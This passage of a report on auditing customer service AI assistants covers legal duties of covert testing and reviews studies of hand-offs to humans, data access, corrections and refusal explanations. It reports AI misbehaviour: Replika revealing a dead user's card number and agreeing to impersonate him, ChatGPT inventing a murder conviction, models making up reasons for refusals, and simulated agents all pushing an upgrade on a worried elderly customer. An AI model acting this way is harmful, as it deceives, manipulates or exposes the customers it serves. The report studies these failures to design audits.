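An auditor based in the EU also has duties under the GDPR, because a chat with a named employee contains personal data. Article 13 generally requires organizations that collect data directly from people to tell them at the time, which is hard to reconcile with a secret test, and it has no general exemption for research. Member states can make exceptions for journalism and academic work, so the auditor should check national law before fieldwork. The auditor should also avoid collecting employees' names wherever possible.

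Article 50 of the AI Act, due to apply from 2 August 2026, generally requires developers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one. A testing program that keeps posing as a customer after an employee joins may well conflict with that rule, which is another reason for a human tester to take over at the hand-off.

### Recording calls

Most US states allow one participant to record a call without telling the other, while France and Germany require everyone's consent, according to Madson and colleagues. California also requires everyone's consent for confidential calls, which matters for any phone test of AB 1609. It is less clear how these rules apply while the caller is speaking only to a machine.

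Madson and colleagues advise against audio recording even where it is legal, and recommend taking notes on a standard form instead. Without a recording, however, a second coder cannot check what the assistant said. A reasonable compromise is to record the automated part of the call, if a lawyer confirms it is lawful, and switch to written notes before an employee answers. Saving the text of a chat is usually less risky, since both sides can already see a written copy.

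### What auditors owe companies afterwards

When fieldwork ends, the auditor should write to every company tested, including those that did well. The letter should explain who ran the study, when, how many conversations it involved and what records the auditor holds. It should also list any disputes or data requests the study left open, so that staff can close them.

Ethics codes usually require researchers to let deceived participants withdraw their data, according to *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*. Employees deceived in an audit should have that option, but the audited companies should not, because those with the worst results would have the most reason to use it.

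An auditor who plans to name a company should give it perhaps three weeks to check its transcripts. The company should be able to correct facts and have its reply published, but not to veto the findings. The transcripts could help a manager identify and punish an employee. Madson and colleagues suggest leaving names, dates and times out of call notes, but an audit of waiting times needs the times. The auditor can keep the times in a restricted file and give the company only the date and the length of the wait, unless the company disputes the result.

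If the auditor finds a mistake after publication, they should correct both the report and the data, and date and explain the correction. They should also send it to the company and to any regulator or journalist who received the original figures.

The auditor should encrypt transcripts and keep the file that links testers to their accounts in a separate place. Names and account numbers should be removed before anything goes to an automated judge, because a commercial model's provider is another outside company receiving the data. The auditor should also set a deletion date in advance that leaves time for companies to reply and for other researchers to check the results.

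## What tests have found when customers ask for a human

At least four companies have published tests of live customer service chatbots, and all four sell research, software or services to businesses that use such chatbots. None reports how often customers who asked for a person got one, or that it chose the chatbots at random. The most detailed evidence on hand-offs comes from a 2024 experiment at Alibaba, but in that experiment software or staff decided when a person should step in.

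### The research behind New York's proposal

When New York City proposed its rule on automated customer service in October 2026, it cited research by Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy. In its summary announcing the proposal, Protect Borrowers called this "new research" but did not describe the method. It is unclear whether the researchers tested chatbots or gathered complaints, so it is too early to cite the work as evidence of a failure rate.

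Protect Borrowers' earlier work on Bilt, *Bilt’s Embrace of Agentic AI to Provide Customer Service Highlights Emerging Risks* (2026), relied on complaints in customers' testimonials and in social media posts that a journalist collected. A law student in Boston said that Bilt had paid her rent almost a week late. When she complained, a text bot replied that it was too busy and told her to email. Her email got a generic automated reply. Other cardholders were reportedly told that "live specialist support isn't available due to high volume".

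If these accounts are accurate, the second failure occurred because the assistant had nobody to pass customers to. It seems to have detected that they wanted a specialist, so the failure had little to do with language. An auditor would want to look for the same problem at other companies.

According to Brinsa, the city's justification for the rule also cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner. Customers who had used a chatbot got returns and cancellations resolved 58% of the time, but billing disputes only 17% of the time. These figures measure whether the problem was solved, and some of those customers may never have wanted a person.

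A pharmacy customer wrote in a public comment on the proposal that they had to yell at an AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message. The customer would have been happy with a voicemail inbox. An audit that counts only live transfers would miss solutions like this, which is a good reason to record callbacks and messages as separate outcomes.

The quality of the evidence will matter more if other places copy the rule. According to Sundaram, the city's consumer commissioner, Samuel Levine, told reporters that "every jurisdiction should do this".

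### Whether a hand-off counts as a success

Entermind, a data and AI consultancy, tested 24 leading Malaysian chatbots in travel, telecoms, online retail and financial services. According to Malaysian Business, they scored an average of 49.5% on Entermind's quality index. Eleven scored below 40% and seven above 70%. Six only greeted customers and handed them over to a human agent.

Those six are poor examples of AI, but a customer who wants a person might prefer them to most of the others, provided that someone answers. Malaysian Business gives no waiting times. The six are also an extreme version of the assistant that control conversations are meant to detect.

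Only three of the 24 chatbots could complete a transaction, such as a refund or a flight change, within the chat. Customers of the other 21 had to do this another way, and many presumably needed an employee. It would therefore be useful to know how often the 18 chatbots that did more than greet people handed off problems they couldn't solve, but an average quality score doesn't show this.

Entermind chose the chatbots, designed the index and graded the results. Its chief executive, Prashant Kumar, blames the gap on poor design rather than a lack of technology, and companies can hire a consultancy to fix poor design. These are reasons to want to see the scripts and transcripts, though they don't make the scores wrong.

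In *Chatbot Mystery Shopping*, Dehaye and Yue (2025) describe a similar exercise by their employer, TDCX, an outsourcing company that sells customer service and AI services. TDCX assessed chatbots on 14 questions in industries including banking, government, telecoms and retail. The chatbots scored 73% for conversation, 60% for effectiveness and 66% for user experience.

Only one of the 14 questions was about hand-offs. It asked whether a chatbot that could not resolve an issue offered a "seamless handoff to a live agent", and it counted towards the user experience score. Dehaye and Yue write that the chatbots "often failed to connect to live support", but give no figure for this and do not say how many chatbots they tested.

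The missing hand-off score can't be worked out from the 66%. If the five user experience questions had equal weight, the hand-off score could have been 0% with the other four averaging 82.5%, or 100% with the others averaging 57.5%.

In TDCX's scoring, Dehaye and Yue also count it as a shortcoming in effectiveness when conversations still needed human agents, and as a shortcoming in user experience when the chatbot did not connect customers to one. Both criticisms are reasonable, because a good assistant solves what it can and passes on the rest. But a company that started transferring more customers could gain on one score and lose on the other, and a reader would not know which score reflected the effect on customers.

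TDCX published its results in March 2025, so they describe older chatbots. Newer models probably understand customers better, but using them doesn't increase the number of employees on shift.

### Chatbots as a reason to abandon a purchase

In Inside Retail's *Online CX Index special edition*, Mareile Osthus presents figures from Humii, the company she founded and runs. Humii analyzes online shopping journeys and uses mystery shoppers. In 2026 it added "chatbot obstruction" to its list of reasons shoppers leave before checkout. This accounted for 3.4% of all reasons at the beginning of the year and nearly 7% six months later. For some retailers it was as high as 35%.

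The increase is hard to interpret because these figures are shares of the reasons for leaving. Suppose chatbots accounted for 34 of 1,000 reasons in January. If retailers then halved all their other problems, chatbots would account for 34 of 517, or 6.6%, even though they obstructed no more shoppers than before. Such a rapid improvement is unlikely. It is more plausible that more shops installed chatbots, or that the people recording the reasons got used to the new category. The chatbots may also have become worse, but the figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

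"Obstruction" also covers much more than being unable to reach a person. The chatbot of The Iconic, an online fashion retailer, failed to recognise the typo "retrun" when Humii asked about a return label. The chatbot of BWS, a chain of liquor stores, responded to a request for alcohol-free prosecco with "Have a nice day." Osthus writes that too many chatbots send shoppers in circles, and she advises retailers always to provide a route to a human. But none of her examples involves a request for a human, and she gives no separate figure for such requests.

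Osthus describes "thousands" of shopping journeys without giving an exact number, a script or a scoring rule. She also recommends that retailers stress-test their chatbots, which Humii has done before and would presumably take on as work. She is a former executive of The Iconic, one of the retailers she criticizes.

Two of her observations are worth checking in an audit. She reports that many shoppers now refuse to use a chat window unless they know a human is behind it. If so, a company could have few failed hand-offs because the customers who most wanted a person never opened the chat. Humii's mystery shoppers also disliked having to give an email address before getting any help. An auditor could code this requirement as a demand for unnecessary data, unless the company needed the address to reply later.

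### Hints sent to banks' chatbots

For *What's missing in banks' AI efforts* (2026), SpringFour, which sells banks a database of nonprofit and government programs for people in financial difficulty, tried messages such as "I can't pay my bills" and "I need help with rent" on AI chat agents at major banks. The agents directed it to bill payments or account FAQs, or gave other replies that didn't address the problem.

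An assistant that answers "I can't pay my bills" by explaining how to pay a bill has clearly misunderstood, but it is harder to say what a good answer would be. The customer might want a payment plan, a charity's phone number or a person to talk to, and a panel of readers would probably disagree about which. SpringFour, which sells lists of assistance programs, prefers that assistants respond with such a list. It did not record whether any assistant offered to connect the customer with an employee.

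SpringFour also did not name the banks or count the conversations. Still, its messages are closer than "Connect me to a person" to how customers in trouble might write. An auditor could check the messages with panels before reusing them, and add a control message such as "How do I change the date of a bill payment?"

### Whether it matters when a person steps in

An assistant may transfer a customer to an employee only after several unhelpful replies, and by then the employee may find it harder to put things right. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. One of the five researchers works for Alibaba.

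In August 2024 Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent, while another 345 continued without one. The agent handled only standardized problems, which made up 5.8% of the study's 680,676 chats. Supervisors could take over a chat at any time, and software alerted them if the agent seemed to be failing. They still answered all the other chats themselves.

The researchers compared how each group's results changed after the agent's launch. For standardized problems, the agent shortened chats by 16.8% on average but lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. It did not significantly change how many customers contacted the company again about the same issue within seven days.

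Random assignment makes this good evidence about the effect of introducing the agent. To study hand-offs, the researchers then took the 11,069 chats that the agent had started and matched each one with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The differences depended on who stepped in and why:

| What happened | Chats | Length of chat | Customers returning within seven days | Rating (out of 5) |
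|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem the AI couldn't solve | 4,879 | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 954 | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in before any alert | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 3,874 | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.86 |

The fall of 3.2 points in returning customers does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

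Frustration alerts tended to come late in a chat, much later than the other two kinds of takeover. After a frustration alert, workers replied more slowly, sent fewer messages, and did less to gather information or suggest solutions, but showed about as much empathy as in other takeovers. The researchers suspect that workers saw these customers as a lost cause and stopped trying.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not randomize when workers stepped in. The software picked out 954 customers because they seemed unhappy, and the matched customers in the other group had not been selected that way. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics, which may not fully capture how easily a customer gets upset. Some of the 954 would probably have given a low rating even if a person had helped them from the start. Workers who stepped in early may also have chosen chats they thought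 they could save.

Customers rated only 17% of all chats. At that rate, the fall of 0.93 points would be based on about 160 ratings from customers in the frustrated group. Alibaba could measure the effect of timing properly by randomly varying how quickly its software alerts a worker.

Another reason for testers to record which message prompted an offer of a person is that a late transfer may make the employee's job harder. For example, an assistant might ignore "Is there anyone who can actually look at my account?" and transfer the customer only once she is angry.

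Wang and colleagues had no category for customers who asked for a person, so we can't tell from their study whether Alibaba honored such requests. A current AI agent would also probably solve many of the problems that the one in the study could not solve in 2024.

### Whether customers ask for a person too soon

Companies can reasonably object that some customers ask for an employee before trying the assistant. If so, a fall in hand-offs could mean that the assistant is solving more problems.

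The Alibaba results partly support this. Where nobody stepped in, chats were much shorter and customers were not significantly more likely to come back. There was also a small benefit for customers in the 94% of chats that the AI could not handle and that still needed a person. Those chats became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers could give them more attention.

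However, customers served only by the agent gave much lower ratings. The researchers think these customers disliked how the agent communicated, since its answers seemed to resolve their problems about as often. Another possibility is that some gave up, which the seven-day figure would not capture.

*Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) provides more direct evidence that people avoid chatbots too much. In its experiments, participants could either wait in a queue for a server who was certain to resolve their request or start immediately with one that had a known chance of failing. If it failed, they had to queue for a second server. The waits were real, so participants who chose poorly lost time.

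Participants chose the immediate option less often than they would have if their only aim had been to save time on average. This happened even when the researchers removed all mention of humans and bots. People disliked both the uncertainty and the prospect of a transfer. In the first experiment, learning that the immediate option was a chatbot made them even less likely to choose it, but only when the waits were long.

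Trying the chatbot first saves time only if it succeeds often enough. Suppose reaching a person and getting an answer takes 10 minutes, while trying the chatbot takes two. Starting with the chatbot then takes an average of 2 + (1 − *p*) × 10 minutes, where *p* is its chance of success, so it saves time if *p* is above 20%. At the success rates in the Gartner survey, starting with the chatbot would take an average of 6.2 minutes for a customer returning a product and 10.3 minutes for one disputing a bill, who would do better to ask for a person immediately. The survey dates from 2023, and better assistants could change the result for billing disputes.

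This calculation assumes that a customer can always reach a person after the chatbot fails, and that the person solves the problem. Both were true by design in Kagan's experiments, but an audit needs to check whether they are true at a real company. A customer who has been stuck in a chatbot loop before has a good reason to ask for a person at the start.

Kagan and colleagues also surveyed 400 people about a recent customer service experience. Chatbots had resolved 34% to 42% of requests, and live agents 79% to 87%. The comparison is imperfect because people may take harder problems to live agents, or easier ones, and may remember bad experiences better. But it suggests that many customers who prefer a person do so because of their own past experiences.

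Companies can reduce hand-offs without making employees harder to reach. In the experiments, more people chose the chatbot when they could see the average total wait for each option. When waits were short, telling people which requests the chatbot could not handle also led more of them to choose it. Kagan and colleagues estimate that such changes could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% in a moderately busy system. They also recommend giving customers faster access to a person after a chatbot fails.

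An audit can allow for the companies' objection by recording both whether the assistant solved the problem and whether it handed the customer over to a person. Few people would call it a failure if a customer only hinted at wanting a person and the assistant immediately refunded her late fee. But if she had plainly asked for a person twice, the assistant would not have honored her request, however good its answer. Counting how often the assistant offers a person would not be enough on its own, as Airbnb's test of its support assistant showed.

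### Explicit and implicit requests in these results

None of the four commercial tests reports a success rate for explicit requests for a person. SpringFour's messages include implicit requests, but these suggest a need for financial help more clearly than a wish to talk to someone. Entermind, TDCX and Humii do not separate explicit from implicit requests in their published results. The wording of a request makes no difference with Entermind's six greeting-only chatbots, because they hand over every customer.

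The Alibaba hand-offs did not depend on the customer asking for a human. The chats that software flagged for frustration probably include some hints that the customer wanted a person, such as a complaint that she has explained the problem three times, and some plain demands for one. The published results do not separate the two.

Surveys and the chatbot complaints received by the CFPB have the same limitation. *Vulnerable People Trapped in ‘AI Doom loops’* reports a survey in which 23% of respondents said they had been able to reach a human easily, and 52% said automated systems rarely or never resolved their issue without a human. The 23% is not a success rate even for requests in general, because the survey also counted people who had not recently contacted their provider.

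## What tests have found on data access, correction and explanation

Researchers know much less about how assistants handle requests for data, corrections and explanations than about requests for a human. Nobody appears to have published a test in which customers asked a company's live customer service assistant for a copy of their data, a change to a record or the reasons for a refusal. The closest evidence comes from a small audit of two consumer chatbots, a study of Finnish health websites, two legal complaints about ChatGPT and a set of simulations.

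### Asking chatbots for a dead user's data

For *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou opened three accounts on ChatGPT and three on Replika, an AI companion app. They gave each account an invented name, age, country, set of hobbies and credit card number. A day later they asked each chatbot six questions about what would happen to the data after the user died.

In three of the questions, the tester wrote as the account's owner and asked about deleting the chats, verifying the owner's death, and transferring the account to the owner's children. In the others, the tester claimed to be a friend of an owner who had died and asked the chatbot to delete the chat history, reveal the owner's age and card number, and pretend to be the owner.

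ChatGPT consistently referred requests to transfer or delete a dead owner's account to OpenAI. It refused to reveal the owner's details or imitate the owner, but it indicated that someone with access to the account could have the chat history deleted without proving that the owner had died. Replika also referred formal requests to its support staff, but it disclosed personal and financial information to someone claiming to be the owner's friend and agreed to imitate the owner.

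Six accounts and six questions make only 36 combinations, and van Kempen and colleagues call the findings preliminary. They do not give counts for each question. They point out that privacy law generally doesn't cover the dead. Replika's answers are therefore better evidence of a weak safeguard than of a breach of the law. The friend was already logged in and might have found the card number by scrolling back through the chat.

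The main gap for an audit of access requests is that no tester asked for the same details in the role of the living owner. ChatGPT was right to refuse the friend, but a chatbot that refused everyone would have done equally well on that question. An auditor would need to add a matched request from the owner, such as "What have you got saved about me?", and count a refusal as a failure.

A chatbot can also describe a deletion process that its company doesn't have, so the auditor should compare its answer with the written policy and then check whether the data is gone. The invented card number is useful for this second check because a chatbot might guess a user's country, but if it produces the right 16 digits, it must still have access to them.

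### Whether users know enough to make a request

A customer who wants the data from a chat has to know who keeps it. In *Examining Transparency Requirements for AI-Based Chatbots and Websites*, Vesala, Rauti and colleagues (2026) looked at what Finland's well-being services counties tell their users. These counties are the regional authorities that run public health and social care. The researchers found working chatbots on 12 of the 21 counties' websites. They sent each chatbot scripted questions about a cold, chest pain and medication, and read the websites' privacy policies.

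Only one of the 12 chatbots told users that it was an AI before the conversation began. None of the privacy policies mentioned the chatbots, so a patient who typed in her symptoms could not learn from the policy who received them or how long they would be kept. The researchers could not identify the developer of six of the chatbots.

The AI Act's disclosure rule did not yet apply when the researchers tested the 12 chatbots, so the 11 that did not disclose AI use cannot be counted as breaches. Only two of the 12 clearly used generative AI. Most of the others seemed to rely on menus and keywords, and the Act may not cover such simple systems. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 set some new deadlines, according to *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), so anyone repeating the study would need to check the current ones.

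The missing privacy information is a more immediate problem, since the GDPR applies whatever technology a chatbot uses. Vesala and colleagues also recorded the websites' network traffic and found that 10 of the 12 sent details, such as the pages a user had visited, to outside companies. They saw no sign that the chatbots shared conversations this way, but traffic from a user's browser can't show what a county or its vendor does with a conversation on its own servers.

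A chatbot recognized a cold only when researchers described it in Finnish, and chest pain only when they described it in English. Auditors who test in a single language could miss such failures.

The researchers made no requests for data, so their study can't show whether the counties would have honored one. It suggests that some patients would not know what to ask for, or whom to ask.

### noyb's complaints about ChatGPT

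*ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), by the privacy group noyb, describes the best-documented correction request to an AI company. ChatGPT repeatedly got a public figure's date of birth wrong, and he asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to give him a copy of the data it held on him.

OpenAI refused to correct the date, saying it was not possible. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (Christakis, 2024) reports the company's argument that this would interfere with the public's right to be informed. On the access request, noyb reported that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data it processed, its sources or its recipients.

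This account comes from the complainant, who Christakis writes was presumably noyb's own founder, Max Schrems. But it is consistent with OpenAI's published policy in late 2024, in which the company invited people to report false statements about themselves, warned that it might not be able to correct every one, and offered to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers instead.

noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes the second complaint, which concerns a much more harmful error. When a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself, it told him that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the story included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

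ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI added web search, which the chatbot now uses when someone asks who a person is. In BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said that the complaint was about an earlier version and that search had improved accuracy. When noyb announced the complaint, it warned that the false information might still be in the model. It asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. noyb's announcement does not mention any request from Holmen to OpenAI, so his case provides less evidence than the first about how the company responds to correction requests.

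Neither case has produced a published ruling. Austria's regulator tried to settle the first one, and in June 2024 OpenAI sent a further reply to the access request, which noyb considered incomplete. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator for OpenAI in the EU, passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units in January 2025. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in December 2025. Jansen confirmed in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* in October 2026 that the Irish regulator is also handling the Norwegian complaint. noyb listed that case as pending in late November 2026, with no new entry since June 2025.

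Other European cases don't give auditors a standard either. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), only Italy's regulator had reached a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, fining OpenAI €15 million. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, but it had not yet published its reasons, and the regulator could still appeal. Regulators have still changed OpenAI's practices without a lasting fine. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice and let people opt out of having their data used for training.

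### Correcting a record and correcting a model

We can learn little from these complaints about what happens when a bank customer reports an old address. The bank keeps her address in a database, and an assistant with the right permissions can update it. ChatGPT has no comparable entry for a stranger's birthday. It generates the date from patterns in its training data, so the date may vary between conversations, and an engineer can't simply find and overwrite a wrong one.

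Regulators disagree about what the law requires in that situation. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not contain personal data. On this view, people can demand corrections to what a chatbot writes about them, but not to the model. Critics replied that if personal data comes out of a model, the model must contain it. Christakis finds Hamburg's focus on outputs more practical, partly because constant retraining would be expensive and might not remove the error. He reports that French and German regulators seem to prefer a case-by-case approach.

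In *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, its response to a consultation that began in May 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) concludes that organizations need a way to honor requests about training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the model as well. Developers had argued that they should handle corrections with output filters, which stop a chatbot from displaying certain information. The ICO answered that filters may not be enough because they leave the data in the model. It also wrote that the industry had given it no "clear and verifiable evidence" of practical measures that would let people exercise their rights.

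One large developer told the ICO that the companies deploying a model should be mainly responsible for people's rights. The ICO's view is that where the developer and the deploying company are jointly responsible for the data, they must work out which is better placed to respond. A customer using an assistant built on another company's model could easily be sent from one company to the other, so an auditor should record and follow every referral.

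In a customer service audit, most corrections will concern records, but the assistant can still misstate a correct record. After reporting a new address, the tester should therefore both ask the assistant for the address in a new chat and request a copy of the data.

| Address in the copy of the data | Address the assistant gives | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New | New | The correction worked |
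| New | Old | The assistant is reading an outdated copy, or has made a mistake |
| Old | New | The assistant saved the address in its own notes, but the company's letters will still go to the old one |
| Old | Old | Nobody made the correction |

An auditor who asked only the assistant would pass the company in the third row. The customer would probably find out about the problem when a letter failed to arrive.

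Checking whether a model's output has been corrected takes more conversations. A filter may catch "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" but miss a question about a crime in his home town, so the tester needs to try several wordings. If the product allows it, the tester should also turn off web search, because search results may be hiding the original error. Even after 30 answers without the false statement, it could still appear almost one time in ten.

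### Reasons that an assistant makes up

An assistant without access to a lender's reasons for refusing a loan can still write a convincing explanation. Lenders often refuse people because of missed payments, high debts or a short credit history, and any current language model can list these reasons. If the assistant tells a customer that her credit card balance was too high, she has little reason to doubt it.

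A false reason can be worse for her than no answer. She might spend months paying off the card when the lender had confused her with someone else, and miss her chance to challenge the mistake. The assistant may also mix the false reason with correct details from her account, such as the date and amount of her application. The false story about Holmen was believable partly because it included correct details.

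The closest evidence is the *PersonaChatBench* case about free returns. Most of the 20 models admitted that they couldn't see the cause, but three blamed a system error, and one of those added an unsupported detail. A single scripted case can't show how often deployed assistants invent reasons, but it does show that models can do so even when they could admit ignorance.

An auditor has to know the real reason for a refusal to detect an invented one. Shop returns are a good place to start because the rules are public and the stakes are low. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days in the original packaging. A tester buys two identical kettles and tries to return one on day 40 in its box and the other on day 10 without the box. After each refusal, the tester writes to the assistant, "I don't get why you won't take this back."

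The test needs refusals with two different reasons. If the auditor arranged 20 late returns, an assistant that blamed lateness every time would get a perfect score without checking any orders. With 10 late returns and 10 missing boxes, it would be right only about the late returns. Less common reasons, such as a product that the shop excludes from returns, would make guessing even harder.

The auditor also needs written confirmation of each reason from the shop, since it may have refused the kettle for a reason that nobody planned. The assistant's replies can then go into four groups:

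| Reply | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Gives the confirmed reason | Correct explanation |
| Admits that it can't see the reason and offers a way to get it | Route offered; the final result depends on whether the reason arrives |
| Lists common reasons without choosing one | No explanation |
| States a different reason as fact | Wrong explanation |

Testers should not call the last group "invented" without further evidence, because the assistant may have read an outdated record. They can check by asking again in several new chats. If the assistant gives a different reason each time, it is probably guessing, but if it gives the same wrong reason every time, the company's own record may be wrong. Testers can also suggest a false reason in one of the chats ("Was it because I paid by gift card?") to see whether the assistant agrees.

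Loans and insurance claims are harder to test this way. A tester who lies on an application to provoke a refusal could be committing fraud, and even a truthful application may leave a mark on her credit file. It would be safer to recruit people who have a recent refusal letter from a lender giving the specific reasons. They could ask the lender's assistant to explain the decision. The auditor could then compare its answer with the letter, although this would not show whether the letter is right.

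### Simulated tests of legal compliance

There are many more results for models in simulated workplaces. In 2026 Aithos, a research foundation, released a tool called LARA and used it to test 12 leading models in 10 scenarios, with more than 3,000 runs. Each scenario gives a model tools, such as email and customer records, and a task it can complete only by breaking a particular provision of the GDPR or the AI Act. A second AI system plays the user and simulates the tools. Three automated judges decide whether the model complied, and people, including lawyers, reviewed the verdicts.

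Average compliance ranged from 7% for the worst model to 54% for the best, Claude Opus 4.7. In one scenario, the models played a customer service agent with instructions to sell upgrades to everyone. When an elderly customer was worried about routine notifications from her device, every model tried to sell her an upgrade.

These figures are not estimates of how often companies' assistants break the law, because Aithos set up every scenario so that the model's task conflicted with the law. The AI playing the user could also read the model's internal reasoning and adapt its pressure to it. The models had no explicit instruction to obey the law, though a careful company might include one. Aithos warns that the results do not generalize to real deployments. Several of the models now have newer versions.

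None of the 10 scenarios includes a request to correct a record or explain a refusal. In the scenario closest to a data request, a user wants to know which companies a financial app shares data with before handing over sensitive financial information. The app's instructions forbid its assistant to disclose this. Claude Opus 4.7 questioned the instruction every time and usually refused to follow it, but it withheld the information in 8% of runs.

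The result suggests that a company can't count on a model to override a bad instruction, but it doesn't show whether any company gives one. Auditors could learn more by asking assistants in live financial apps the same question, "Who else gets to see this?", before connecting a bank account. They would then make a formal access request and compare the assistant's answer with the company's list of recipients.
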